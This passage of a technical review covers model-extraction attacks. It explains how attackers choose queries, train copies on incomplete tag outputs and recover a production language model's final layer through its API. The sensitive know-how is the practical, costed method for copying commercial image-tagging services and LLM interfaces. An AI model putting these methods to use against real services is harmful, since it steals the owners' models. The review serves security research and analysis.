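The siblings move the other way, each by $\alpha(r-\bar r)\pi(z')$. (The paper also prints a plus sign for the siblings, presumably by mistake, because a good answer would then raise every branch.) The step size $\alpha$ is one divided by the number of times the attacker has drawn that branch. Suppose there are two branches, birds and furniture, both starting at zero. If the first bird picture gets a reward of 0.8 when the average is 0.5, the bird branch rises to 0.15 and the furniture branch falls to −0.15. The probability of drawing a bird next time rises from 50% to 57%.

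The reward has up to three parts. Certainty is the gap between the target's two highest scores, on the theory that a classifier is more confident inside its domain. Disagreement is high when the copy's scores differ from the target's. Diversity stops the attacker from sampling one class over and over, by rewarding scores that are higher than usual for their class:

$$R_{\text{div}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\; y_k - \bar y_k),$$

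where $y_k$ is the target's score for class $k$ on this image and $\bar y_k$ is its recent average.

The table gives the copies' accuracy after 60,000 queries, first with random and then with adaptive sampling.

| Target | ImageNet pool | Open Images pool | Closed-world pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 75.4% → 76.2% | 73.6% → 74.2% | 76.6% → 82.7% |
| CUBS birds | 68.0% → 69.7% | 65.6% → 70.1% | 68.3% → 74.7% |
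| Indoor scenes | 66.5% → 69.9% | 69.9% → 70.2% | 68.3% → 76.3% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 47.7% → 44.6% | 47.0% → 47.7% | 48.9% → 48.3% |

In the two open-world pools, the average gain was only about one percentage point. The copy of the retina classifier got worse in two of the three pools, although Orekondy and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across targets. They noticed that the retina classifier was confident about every image, which made its confidence useless for choosing queries.

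The closed-world gains are larger because that pool contains the target's own training images, and the attacker can learn to find them. For the bird classifier, 10,000 adaptive queries from this pool did as well as 60,000 random ones. A general tagging service probably falls in between. A large collection of web photos should contain pictures for most of its labels, but the attacker won't be able to find its training data by picking the right branch of the tree.

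After training against the bird classifier, with ImageNet as the pool, the groups the attacker was most likely to choose included goldfinches, juncos and indigo buntings, but also tigers and green snakes. The attacker had found the right part of the tree without knowing that the target's classes were birds.

Orekondy and colleagues assume that the target returns all K scores, but the diversity reward doesn't need them all. If the attacker counts a missing label as zero, the label adds nothing to the sum until it first appears, when it adds its whole score. The reward therefore favors new labels most, which is what an attacker wants when the class list is hidden.

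The certainty reward works less well for services that give an image several labels. In Google's example of a street at night, the scores of the top two labels differ by only 0.021. The attacker would conclude that the service barely recognises the image, although both labels are correct. In AWS's tulip example, three labels have the same confidence, so the certainty would be zero. The highest score alone might be a better measure, but these experiments didn't test it.

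The method was still in use in 2026, when Baltz and colleagues ran it with only the disagreement reward, though their targets classified census records, not images.

### Querying where the copy is uncertain

The tree requires a pool that is already labelled. *ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) removed this requirement with active learning, a branch of machine learning that aims to use as few labels as possible. The attacker spends a tenth of the query budget on random images and trains a first copy on the answers. This copy then scores every remaining image in the pool, which takes computation but no queries. A selection rule uses those scores to pick the next batch to send to the target, and the attacker retrains the copy from scratch on all the answers so far. In the main experiments, this cycle ran ten times.

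The paper compares four selection rules with random choice:

- **Uncertainty** picks the images on which the copy's scores have the highest entropy.
- **K-center** picks the image whose scores are farthest from those of every image already chosen, then repeats this until the batch is full.
- **DFAL** (DeepFool-based active learning) works out how much each image would have to change for the copy to switch its label, and picks those that need the smallest change.
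- **DFAL + K-center** uses DFAL to draw up a shortlist and K-center to remove near-duplicates from it.

Pal and colleagues drew their queries from 120,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs, and the target returned only hard labels. The table gives fidelity on the target's own test images.

| Target | Queries | Random | Uncertainty | K-center | DFAL + K-center | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
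| Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 91.6% | 94.6% | 95.8% | 95.4% | |
| | 30,000 | 97.4% | 97.4% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 63.8% | 63.4% | 64.2% | 61.5% | |
| | 30,000 | 76.8% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 78.4% | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs | 10,000 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 70.9% | 70.8% | |
| | 30,000 | 83.8% | 85.5% | 85.9% | 86.7% | 93.7% |

For traffic signs, the combined rule reached 84.3% with 20,000 queries, slightly more than random choice reached with 30,000. It saved far fewer queries on CIFAR-10, where it did worse than random choice with 10,000. Fidelity sometimes fell when the number of queries grew, so differences of about a point are probably noise. Pal and colleagues also say that querying a fraction of the pool gives results comparable to querying all of it. I accept this for the digits, but the other two copies were still about seven points below the whole-pool result.

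The largest gain comes from an earlier version of the work, *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), which also copied a classifier of Fashion-MNIST clothing. With 10,000 queries, fidelity was 62.4% with random choice and 73.5% with the combined rule. With 30,000 queries, it was 71.6% and 83.4%. The benefit of careful selection therefore varies a lot between targets, even when all of them are small.

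The rule for choosing queries also matters less than how much information the target returns. With 10,000 queries against the traffic-sign classifier, the best of the four rules gained five points over random choice, and switching from hard labels to full scores added another 14.

The 2019 version states that the attacker knows the set of possible labels. All four rules depend on this, because they use only the copy's scores, and the copy has no output for a label that the attacker hasn't seen. Suppose the target has an undiscovered label for okapis, and the copy classifies a picture of an okapi as a zebra with high confidence. The picture has low entropy, lies close to the zebras already chosen, and is far from any boundary, so none of the rules would choose it. If the copy instead gave zebra and giraffe similar scores, the uncertainty rule would choose the picture, and the target's answer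 would reveal the new label. But this would be luck, since the rule measures only uncertainty among labels the copy already has.

The query budgets would also be tight. A budget of 10,000 queries allows about 230 per class for 43 kinds of traffic sign, but even 30,000 queries allow only three per label when there are 10,000 labels. A copy trained on so little data might not give useful scores for choosing the next batch.

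### Filtering the pool by the service's description

Both methods need some answers before they can improve on random choice. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, start from the service's own description instead. They tested this on text classifiers, using sentences from Wikipedia as the pool. To copy a classifier of film reviews, they paired every sentence with the prompt "This is a movie review." They scored the pairs with a second language model, trained to predict whether one statement follows from another, and kept the sentences that scored at least 0.95. They then grouped these into one cluster per query and sent the classifier the sentence nearest the centre of each cluster.

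The method did best when the budget was very small. The table compares its average fidelity over ten runs with that of random sentences and ActiveThief's uncertainty rule.

| Target | Queries | Random | Uncertainty | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| | 574 | 47.7% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| IMDB film reviews | 120 | 53.4% | 56.3% | 65.3% |
| | 320 | 63.2% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
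| News topics | 360 | 75.9% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| | 960 | 82.3% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

Rare classes largely explain the hate-speech result. Wikipedia contains little hate speech, and when Dai and colleagues sent random sentences from it to an online detector, one answer outnumbered the other by up to 30 to 1. All ten copies trained on random queries scored almost exactly 45.2%, which suggests that they had learned to give the same answer to everything. With three times as many queries, the uncertainty rule had nearly caught up. The advantage was also smaller for news, probably because Wikipedia's text resembles news.

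The clustering step would carry over to images easily, since any pretrained image network can turn pictures into vectors. For the filter, a model such as CLIP could score how well each picture matches a written description. An attacker copying a traffic-sign classifier could then select the street signs from a large pool before sending any queries. The description of a general tagging service is much less useful, because nearly every photograph matches "objects, places and activities". The attacker needs more specific words to narrow the pool, and can get them from the labels the service returns.

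### Generating the queries

An attacker without a suitable pool of images can train a second network, a generator, to make the queries. The generator turns random numbers into an image, the target labels it, and the copy trains on the pair. Improving the generator is difficult because the usual method calculates how each pixel affects the target's answer, which requires the target's parameters. Earlier methods estimated these effects from extra queries and used about 20 million for CIFAR-10.

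Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, calculate the effects on the copy instead, since the attacker has its parameters. Their method, DFMS-HL, trains the generator and the copy in turns and needs only hard labels. It gives the generator two goals. One is to make images that another network can't tell apart from a set of example pictures, which may be unrelated photographs or just randomly drawn shapes. The other is to cover all the classes evenly, and this is the job of the class-diversity loss. For a batch of $N$ generated images, with $g_k(x_i)$ as the copy's score for class $k$ on image $x_i$, the loss is

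$$L_{\text{div}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\log\alpha_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_k(x_i).$$

This loss is the negative entropy of the batch's average scores, so it is lowest, at $-\log K$, when the average scores are equal for all $K$ classes. With ten classes, the minimum is about −2.30. Before training with this loss, the generator made very few images for three of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Afterwards, it made roughly equal numbers for each class, and the copy's accuracy was about six points higher.

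The formula shows why the attacker has to know K. Suppose the target has 10,000 labels, of which the attacker has seen 200. The copy has 200 outputs, so the sum has 200 terms and its minimum is −log 200, or about −5.30. The generator can reach that minimum without making any images for the other 9,800 labels, and the attacker can't tell from the loss that those labels exist.

Even with the full list of classes, the attacker would need far larger batches or an average over many batches. If each image clearly belongs to one class, a batch of 256 images can cover at most 256 classes, so the loss can't fall below −5.55, while an even spread over 10,000 classes would give −9.21.

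With a generator trained on random shapes, DFMS-HL produced copies that kept 92% of the target's accuracy with ten classes but only 55% with a hundred. On CIFAR-10, with 8 million queries and the same architecture for target and copy, the copy reached 85.9% accuracy, against 93.8% for the target. On CIFAR-100, with 10 million queries, the copy reached 43.6%, against 78.5% for the target. When the generator was trained on CIFAR-10's photographs instead, the CIFAR-100 copy reached 72.8%. Real photographs, even of other classes, apparently mattered much more with the longer list.

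Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* that diversity makes such attacks work. They drop the example pictures and train their generator using only the class-diversity loss. With 20 million queries and full scores, their copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 88.5% accuracy, against 89.6% for the full-score version of Sanyal and colleagues' method, and training took about a third as long.

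To support the argument, Liu and colleagues measured the entropy of the target's answers on six sets of queries. Photographs of celebrities had an entropy of 1.05 and gave a copy with 18.4% accuracy, while CIFAR-100 images had an entropy of 2.16 and gave a copy with 88.8%. Higher entropy did not always give a better copy, since random noise had a slightly higher entropy than photographs of house numbers but gave a worse one. With so few sets, it is also hard to separate the effect of diversity from that of similarity to the target's own images.

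A result from the 2022 paper makes the case stronger. When Sanyal and colleagues used celebrity photographs only as examples for the generator, their CIFAR-10 copy reached 85.8%. The faces themselves were poor queries, but the generator could start from them and spread its images over all ten classes. (It also had millions of queries, far more than there are photographs in the celebrity set.)

An attacker copying a general tagging service has little need for a generator, because suitable photographs are easy to get. The generator used 10 million queries for CIFAR-100's hundred classes. In the 1/rank model, about the same number of random photographs would include 100 examples of the rarest of 10,000 labels. A service that leaves out labels scoring below a cut-off might also return nothing for many of the generated images.

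### Following a label's name

None of these rules uses the words in the target's answers, which may be the most useful part of a tagging service's output. Suppose the target returns the label "khachapuri", a Georgian cheese bread, once in 100,000 random queries. That one example is far too few to train the copy on this class. The attacker also has a public pool of 10 million captioned photographs, and at the same rate, about 100 of them would get this label.

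Another 500 random queries would yield an average of 500/100,000 = 0.005 further examples of "khachapuri". Instead, the attacker can rank the pool by how well each caption or picture matches the name and send the best 500. Assuming the target labels 12% of these "khachapuri", the attacker gets 60 examples. If a share $s$ of the search results gets a label that random pictures get with frequency $q$, searching yields $s/q$ times as many examples per query as random sampling, which here is 12,000. Even a poor search with $s$ = 1% would yield five examples, a thousand times as many as random sampling. For a given $s$, the advantage is larger for rarer labels.

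The gain from directed queries doesn't last, because the pool contains only about 100 suitable pictures, so 5,000 queries can't yield 600 examples. The search also favours typical pictures with helpful captions, so the copy may learn little about how the target classifies a half-eaten khachapuri in bad light. Some names are also ambiguous. A search for "crane" would return both birds and building sites.

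The other 440 answers can also help. Many of those pictures will show other breads, pies and Georgian dishes, and some may return labels that the attacker has never seen. The attacker can start a new search from each of these labels. If a search finds $m$ new labels on average, and $m$ is below one, a single starting label leads on average to $1/(1-m)$ labels in total, including itself. That is two labels when $m$ = 0.5 and ten when $m$ = 0.9. If $m$ is above one, the searches can continue until they run out of related labels.

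Random sampling then needs to find only one member of each family. Suppose 20 related dishes each appear in one picture in a million, and no picture shows more than one of them. After 100,000 random queries, any particular dish is still missing with probability 0.90, but the chance that all 20 are missing is $(1-20/1{,}000{,}000)^{100{,}000}$, or about 0.14. An attacker who follows names therefore has about an 86% chance of finding at least one dish from which to look for the others, though they may not find the whole family.

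The method can't find a label if no related label appears in the answers. If the service also recognises a dozen kinds of weld defect, but the pool contains no pictures of welds, the attacker will get no answer that leads them to search for one. They would have to guess the word or take it from a public list, such as that of Open Images, and then find the pictures elsewhere.

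## Training a copy on incomplete answers

A tagging service returns only a handful of labels for each picture and leaves out thousands, however well the attacker chooses the pictures. The attacker has to decide what the missing labels mean before training, because the copy will learn that assumption.

### One picture, three labels

An incomplete answer doesn't show why a label is missing. Suppose an attacker sends a photograph of a labradoodle on a beach to a service that returns at most three labels, and gets dog, beach and sand. The copy also has outputs for tractor, sea and labradoodle. Tractor is missing because the photograph contains no tractor. The sea is in the photograph, but its label had the fourth-highest score and fell outside the limit (a score threshold could also have removed it). Labradoodle is missing because the service has no such label; the attacker took the word from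 a public list.

The earlier objective for pictures with several labels treats each label as a yes-or-no question. If the attacker counts every returned label as a certain yes, each one adds $-\log q$ to the loss, where $q$ is the copy's score for that label. A missing label adds $-\log(1-q)$ if the attacker counts it as a no, and nothing if the attacker ignores it.

| Label | Returned? | Copy's score | Loss, missing = no | Loss, missing ignored |
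|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | yes | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Beach | yes | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Sand | yes | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Tractor | no | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Sea | no | 0.60 | 0.916 | 0 |
| Labradoodle | no | 0.30 | 0.357 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.009 | 0.685 |

When missing labels count as negatives, nearly half of the loss comes from "sea", which is a correct label. Training changes each logit in proportion to $q - p$, the copy's score minus the target score. With $p = 0$ for "sea", the difference is 0.60, so training lowers the copy's score. If the service's hidden score was 0.78, the difference should have been −0.18, and training should have raised the copy's score.

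Ignoring the missing labels avoids this mistake but causes a worse one. No training picture is then marked as lacking a tractor, so the loss never penalizes the copy for predicting a tractor in every picture. A copy that gave all six labels a probability of 0.99 on every picture would have a loss of only 0.030 here, compared with 13.8 if missing labels counted as negatives.

An attacker will probably treat labels the service doesn't return as negatives in some form, and with a long list of classes almost all of those negatives are right. If 20 of 10,000 labels fit a picture and the service returns ten of them, only ten of the 9,990 negatives (0.1%) are wrong, but those ten are half of the picture's correct labels. The errors do the most harm for labels that usually rank just below the cutoff. If the service returns "sea" for 30% of the pictures that show the sea, and the copy can't distinguish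 those pictures from the rest, it will learn a score of about 0.3 for all of them.

If the service ranks labels by score, the attacker can reduce the harm from missing labels. In the example, suppose "sand" was the last label returned, with a score of 0.80. Any missing label in the service's list must have scored 0.80 or less, so the attacker could penalise the copy only for scoring it above 0.80. The copy's 0.60 for "sea" would then add nothing to the loss. But this limit is too loose to train the copy to give "tractor" a low score, so the attacker would still need to count missing labels as weak negatives. Giving them a tenth of the normal weight would bring the total loss to 0.818.

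Whether the ambiguity of missing labels matters depends on what the attacker wants. It doesn't affect an attacker who wants to reproduce exactly what customers see, because the service did not return "sea" for this picture and the copy shouldn't either. It is a problem for an attacker who wants every correct label or the scores behind the list.

### Designing the copy's outputs

The attacker also has to build a copy without knowing how many labels it will need. One solution is to add an output whenever a new label turns up. The copy's second-to-last layer turns a picture $x$ into a vector $u(x)$ of $h$ numbers, and each label $k$ has its own weights $w_k$ and constant $b_k$:

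$$q_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_k\cdot u(x)+b_k)}}.$$

If $h$ is 2,048, a common width for image networks, each new label adds 2,049 parameters, and 10,000 labels need about 20.5 million. Unlike with softmax, adding an output doesn't change the other scores. If the new label was on the service's list all along, the earlier answers also supply negative examples for it. The copy still needs further training whenever labels are added, which *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of attacks on household robots, describes as the basic limitation of classifiers with a fixed list.

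The alternative is to compare the picture with the label's name. CLIP, the model from 2021 that turns pictures and texts into comparable vectors, does this already. As *Beyond Native Success* (2026) sets out, CLIP's score is the similarity between the two vectors times a learned factor $\gamma$. A copy could use

$$q_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\gamma\, s(x,t_k)+b)}},$$

where $t_k$ is the name of label $k$ and $s$ is the similarity defined earlier. The labels then share all their parameters, and the copy needs only a name to score a new one.

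With this design, the attacker can use image networks other than CLIP's own. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) linearly maps the vectors of other vision models into CLIP's space. For each concept, it averages the text vectors of several captions. It also has to centre the image and text vectors, because CLIP puts them in separate regions.

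The designs differ most clearly in how they handle synonyms. With separate outputs, "mobile phone" and "cell phone" start out unrelated, and each output learns only from its own label's examples. If the copy uses name vectors instead, the two labels have nearly the same vector, so it also learns about one from examples of the other. This is a disadvantage when the service distinguishes labels with similar names, such as Google's "football player" and "soccer player". Separate outputs can distinguish those labels if the attacker uses Google's identifiers.

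Neither design guarantees that a picture labelled "tulip" is also labelled "flower". Separate outputs can give "tulip" 0.9 and "flower" 0.2 on the same picture until enough examples correct them. The name vectors for the two words are close together, but closeness is symmetric, so a picture of a rose, which is also a flower, might get too high a score for "tulip". If the attacker knows the service's hierarchy, a simple rule can add each label's parent classes in either design.

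A copy with a separate output for each label cannot score labels that have never appeared in an answer. If the copy uses label names instead, it can score "okapi" without any examples, provided the attacker thinks of the word. But this ability comes from CLIP's training on 400 million captioned pictures, not from the target, so the score may be correct and still differ from the target's. The copy can also inherit CLIP's weaknesses. *Not What You Asked For* explains that writing inside a picture can compete with what the picture shows, so a mug with "okapi" printed on it might fool the copy but not the target.

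An attacker could combine the designs by starting each new output from the vector of its label's name and then training it on the target's answers. This would give a label with only one example a sensible starting point, while training could move the output away from that point if the label had thousands of examples.

### What the missing scores are worth

Several experiments have measured how much accuracy a copy loses when the target returns less information. In the comparison by Atli and colleagues, hard labels reduced accuracy far more for the copies of the bird and Caltech-256 classifiers than for the copy of the traffic-sign classifier. Accuracy for the copy of the retina classifier, which has only five classes, fell from 59.3% to 54.7%.

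Small differences in this experiment may be noise. With full scores, the retina copy was about six points better than in the same paper's main experiment, while the other four copies were worse, by as much as 17 points for CIFAR-10. The five points that the retina copy lost with hard labels could therefore easily be noise, but the losses for birds and Caltech-256 are too large to be noise.

About a dozen of the 47 papers reviewed by Oliynyk and colleagues repeated the comparison between hard labels and scores, mostly on targets with short class lists. The copies that Asano and Saeed trained on patches of an image of a city street are a better guide to long lists. Using hard labels instead of scores reduced their accuracy about three times as much on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, as on CIFAR-100, which has 100.

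The large losses probably have as much to do with the queries as with the number of classes. The label "beagle" gives the copy most of what it can learn from a clear photograph of a beagle. For a patch of a street, the top label is nearly arbitrary, and the copy learns mainly from how the target spreads its scores over the other classes. The traffic sign classifier is an exception, since ordinary photographs and hard labels were enough to copy it. A tagging service gets the ordinary photographs it was built for and may return ten labels for each. Hiding scores should therefore protect its common labels less than it protected Atli and colleagues' bird classifier. Rare labels are harder to predict, because they may be missing from most of the answers where they belong.

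### A target trained on a billion images

The ImageNet experiment by Jagielski and colleagues is the largest test of an attacker who has suitable photographs. The copies described so far learned only from pictures that the attacker had sent to the target. Jagielski and colleagues also tried semi-supervised training, which adds pictures without labels. The attacker sent the target a tenth of ImageNet and used the other 1.2 million or so images as the unlabeled pictures.

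They gave the copy a second task, which was to guess how far someone had rotated a picture. The attacker can create the answers for free by turning each of $N$ pictures by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If $r_j(x_i)$ is the score that the copy gives to the correct rotation $j$ of picture $x_i$, the extra loss is

$$L_{\text{rot}} = -\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\log r_j(x_i).$$

To do well on this, the copy has to learn what upright dogs and houses look like, which also helps it classify them. The table shows how often the true class of a test image was among the larger copy's five best guesses. The target reached 97.2%.

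| Images with labels | Source of the labels | Without rotation task | With rotation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | Human annotators | 83.5% | 85.1% |
| A tenth | Target, all 1,000 scores | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| A tenth | Target, top five scores | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| All | Human annotators | 93.7% | not run |
| All | Target, all 1,000 scores | 94.3% | not run |
| All | Target, top five scores | 94.2% | not run |

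The unlabelled pictures alone improved the network by 1.6 points, slightly more than the target's answers did. In every row, the top five scores worked about as well as all 1,000. But sending ten times as many queries raised the copy's result by more than nine points, far more than either technique did.

These copies look closer to the target when scored on five guesses than on one. On a single guess, the best copy trained on a tenth of the images was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the same method with human labels and 84.2% for the target. The copy was about 20 points behind the target even though the attacker made 130 queries per class and had pictures of every class. Fidelity figures also need caution, because a network can agree with the target without learning from its answers. Without the rotation task, the copy had a five-guess fidelity of 86.4%, while the network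 trained only on human labels had 85.0%.

Semi-supervised training helped much more when the class list was short. Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch, in which the copy guesses labels for the unlabelled pictures and then trains on its own guesses. With 250 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, MixMatch raised the copy's accuracy from 53.4% to 88.0%, which was higher than the 86.5% reached with 4,000 queries and no MixMatch. With 4,000 queries and MixMatch, accuracy was 93.3%, compared with 95.8% for the target.

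Copying a tagging service with 10,000 labels would take far more than the 250,000 queries implied by 25 queries per class, because the attacker in the experiment knew the class list and used unlabelled pictures from the target's own training set, where the ten classes were equally common. A copy can also predict only labels it already has, so it may label an okapi as a zebra, and training on that prediction would reinforce the mistake.

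### Services that return vectors or sentences

Some services avoid the missing-label problem because they don't return labels. An embedding service turns each picture into a vector $f(x)$ for customers to use in search or in classifiers of their own. Researchers have copied the networks behind such services directly, in attacks called StolenEncoder and Cont-Steal. The simplest way to train such a copy $g$ is to minimise the average squared distance between its vectors and the target's:

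$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|g(x_i)-f(x_i)\|^2.$$

A vector of 2,048 numbers is a complete answer whatever the picture shows. But it comes without label names, so the attacker needs some labelled pictures to turn the copied vectors into a classifier.

Researchers have studied this type of attack less than attacks that copy classifiers. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, and almost half were about image classifiers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* lists attacks on other vision models, including models that detect objects, translate one image into another, or generate images from text.

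A model that describes pictures in free text gives the attacker a sequence of words $y_1, \dots, y_L$. The copy learns to predict each word from the picture and the words before it, by minimising

$$-\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p(y_l \mid y_1,\dots,y_{l-1},x).$$

Each word therefore works like a hard label from a very long list. The attacker doesn't need to discover that list, because a pretrained language model already has a vocabulary. But a missing label is still ambiguous. If a chest X-ray report doesn't mention a pacemaker, the patient may not have one, or the model may have left it out. The attacker can sometimes find out which by asking a follow-up question, which a service that only returns tags doesn't allow.

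*Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (Shen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to copy a model that writes medical reports. The attacker had no medical images and used small photographs from CIFAR-100 instead. The target's reports on these were simple and repetitive, and few mentioned a disease. Similarly, random queries to a classifier can fail to trigger some of its labels.

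To get more varied reports, Shen and colleagues first trained a copy on the repetitive ones. They then used an openly available language model to write examples of normal and abnormal findings. They used the copy's parameters to alter each photograph slightly, so that the copy became more likely to produce one of these findings. They sent the altered photograph to the target and added the new report to the training data. The table compares this method, ADA-STEAL, with random queries on two sets of real X-rays. The scores measure how well the medical findings in each report, and the relations between them, match those in a radiologist's report.

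| Test set | Target | Copy before training | Random queries | ADA-STEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 20.7 | 0.7 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| IU X-ray | 26.1 | 0.3 | 14.0 | 19.4 |

The altered photographs helped, but random ones had already brought the copy to more than half of the target's score, which doesn't support the paper's claim that existing attacks are ineffective against such models. A second copy reached 25.8 on IU X-ray, almost the same as the target. But it was the target with a general language model in place of the medical one, so its image-processing part may already have had medical training, which makes the copy in the table the cleaner test. All of these scores compare reports with a radiologist's, so they measure accuracy rather than fidelity to the target.

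Most of the other recent evidence comes from text-only models. *SODA* (2026) describes fine-tuning on the target's written answers as the usual method when an attacker can't see any scores. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, added a second network that learns to tell the copy's answers from the target's, and trained the copy to fool it. Their 14-billion-parameter copy became comparable to its target, GPT-5-Chat, on one automatic evaluation of chat answers. Two models can write equally good answers and still disagree often, so this result also gives little evidence about fidelity.

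Choosing queries can resemble searching for new labels by name. One attack in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) starts with three questions and fills a budget of 1,000 by adding 498 from templates and 499 follow-ups to earlier answers.

### When a long list reveals the layer before it

A long list of outputs can also give away something that a short one can't. The last layer of a classifier multiplies the vector $u(x)$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per label, so the logits are

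$$z(x) = W\,u(x).$$

If there are 10,000 labels and $u(x)$ has 2,048 numbers, every list of 10,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 columns of $W$. After 2,048 sufficiently different pictures, the logits for any further picture are a weighted sum of those the attacker has already seen. The attacker can make each answer a column of a matrix and compute the matrix's rank, which is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The rank stops rising at 2,048, which reveals the width of the layer. (If each label also has a constant, the rank can be one higher.) With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the rank would stop at 1,000 because the matrix has only 1,000 rows, and the attacker would learn only that the layer is at least that wide.

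Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this argument to language models, which choose each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the rank levelled off at 2,048, the model's width. They also found the widths of two older OpenAI models, 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and OpenAI confirmed both. For less than $20, they recovered the whole last layer of the two models, except for an unknown $h \times h$ matrix that mixes its columns.

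Carlini and colleagues had no direct access to the logits, because OpenAI's interface returned only the top five log-probabilities. But the interface also let customers raise the logits of chosen words, so they worked through the vocabulary by pushing four words at a time into the top five. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

The result has limited practical value. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover more than the last layer. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which independently found the same weakness, argues that knowing the width does not give a competitor the full last layer or improve the competitor's own model.

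This attack doesn't readily work on a tagging service that returns only ten labels. Each new picture adds 2,048 unknown numbers in $u(x)$ but only ten scores, so the gap between unknowns and equations grows with every query. With all 10,000 scores, each picture would provide more equations than unknowns. Carlini and colleagues likewise needed at least as many logits per prompt as the layer is wide, and an attacker has no obvious way to collect that many from a service that doesn't let users promote chosen labels.

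The scores would also have to be logits, or something the attacker can convert into logits. An unknown conversion destroys the pattern. For example, a table of logits with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because the second row is twice the first. The logistic function changes the rows to about (0.73, 0.88) and (0.88, 0.98), which raises the rank to 2.

If the owner built the service on a public pretrained network and trained only the last layer, the attacker can compute $u(x)$ for every picture. Carlini and colleagues mention earlier work that recovered a private last layer in this situation. Only 2,049 unknowns remain per label, so about 2,049 suitable answers containing that label would be enough to solve for them. The attacker would still need to know how the service turns logits into scores, which Ilyas and colleagues could not work out for Google's service.

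## Copies of only some classes and what they reveal

An attacker who only wants to recognise 20 kinds of Georgian food can save a lot of money by leaving out a tagging service's other labels, such as those for tractors or weld defects. If the service returns the right label for 12% of search results, as in the khachapuri example, collecting 100 examples of each dish takes about 17,000 queries, or $24 at Google's list price. But the attacker still has to train the copy to reject pictures of everything else.

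### Chosen and accidental gaps

The copy of the 20 dishes is class-targeted because the attacker chose its set of labels, S, in advance. A copy can also be partial by accident, if the attacker wanted the whole list but some labels never appeared in the answers. A class-targeted copy and an accidentally partial one can have identical outputs and still fail in different ways.

An attacker who chose S knows that other labels exist and can add an output for "none of these". The search for the chosen classes already supplies most of the training data for this output. In the search for khachapuri, 88% of the answers didn't contain the label, and many of the pictures that got those answers showed other breads, which the copy has to learn to reject. A few of these negatives will be wrong, as with any missing label. An attacker who missed a class by accident has no pictures of it and doesn't know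 that the copy needs any.

A copy can have both kinds of gap. Suppose an attacker tries to copy all of a service's labels for car damage but has never come across its label for hail damage. S is then smaller than intended, and no test on S will reveal this.

Without a "none of these" output, a softmax copy must give every picture a label from S. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as "bird" and "big cat", trained classifiers on 15 of them, and showed these classifiers pictures of the other 15. In one test, the classifiers tended to label insects and beetles as spiders, and trains and boats as large vehicles. A copy restricted to S would probably also wrongly accept the pictures from outside S that most resemble its own classes.

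### Measuring success on a chosen set

Accuracy and fidelity over all inputs say little about a class-targeted copy, because most inputs lie outside S. For a picture $x$ with true label $y$, and with $\hat f(x)$ and $\hat g(x)$ as the top labels of the target and the copy, the useful measures are

$$\text{accuracy on } S = P\big(\hat g(x) = y \mid y \in S\big),$$

$$\text{fidelity on } S = P\big(\hat g(x) = \hat f(x) \mid \hat f(x) \in S\big),$$

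$$\text{false acceptance} = P\big(\hat g(x) \in S \mid y \notin S\big).$$

The vertical bar means "among pictures for which". An attacker who wants a faithful replica would replace $y$ with $\hat f(x)$ in the last formula. The copy then gets no penalty for accepting a picture that the target also wrongly accepted.

A copy can score very well on the first two measures and still be useless. Suppose that 0.2% of the inputs belong to S, that the copy detects 95% of them, and that it falsely accepts 1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 pictures, 200 belong to S and the copy accepts 190 of them. It also accepts 998 of the other 99,800. Only 190 of the 1,188 accepted pictures, or 16%, belong to S. In general, if a share $\rho$ of the inputs belongs to S, and the copy has detection rate $d$ and false-acceptance rate $a$, the share of accepted pictures that belong to S is

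$$\frac{\rho d}{\rho d + (1-\rho)a}.$$

The false-acceptance rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.19% for half of the accepted pictures to belong to S, and to about 0.02% for 90% of them to belong. The attacker can lower this rate by raising the score the copy needs to accept a picture, but the copy will then also reject more pictures from S.

Measuring rates this low takes many test pictures. If the copy accepts none of 3,000 random pictures from outside S, the attacker can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. A few hundred pictures would be too few to show this. The test pictures should also resemble the inputs the copy will receive in use, since a copy that rejects every picture of a tractor may still accept many pictures of pizza.

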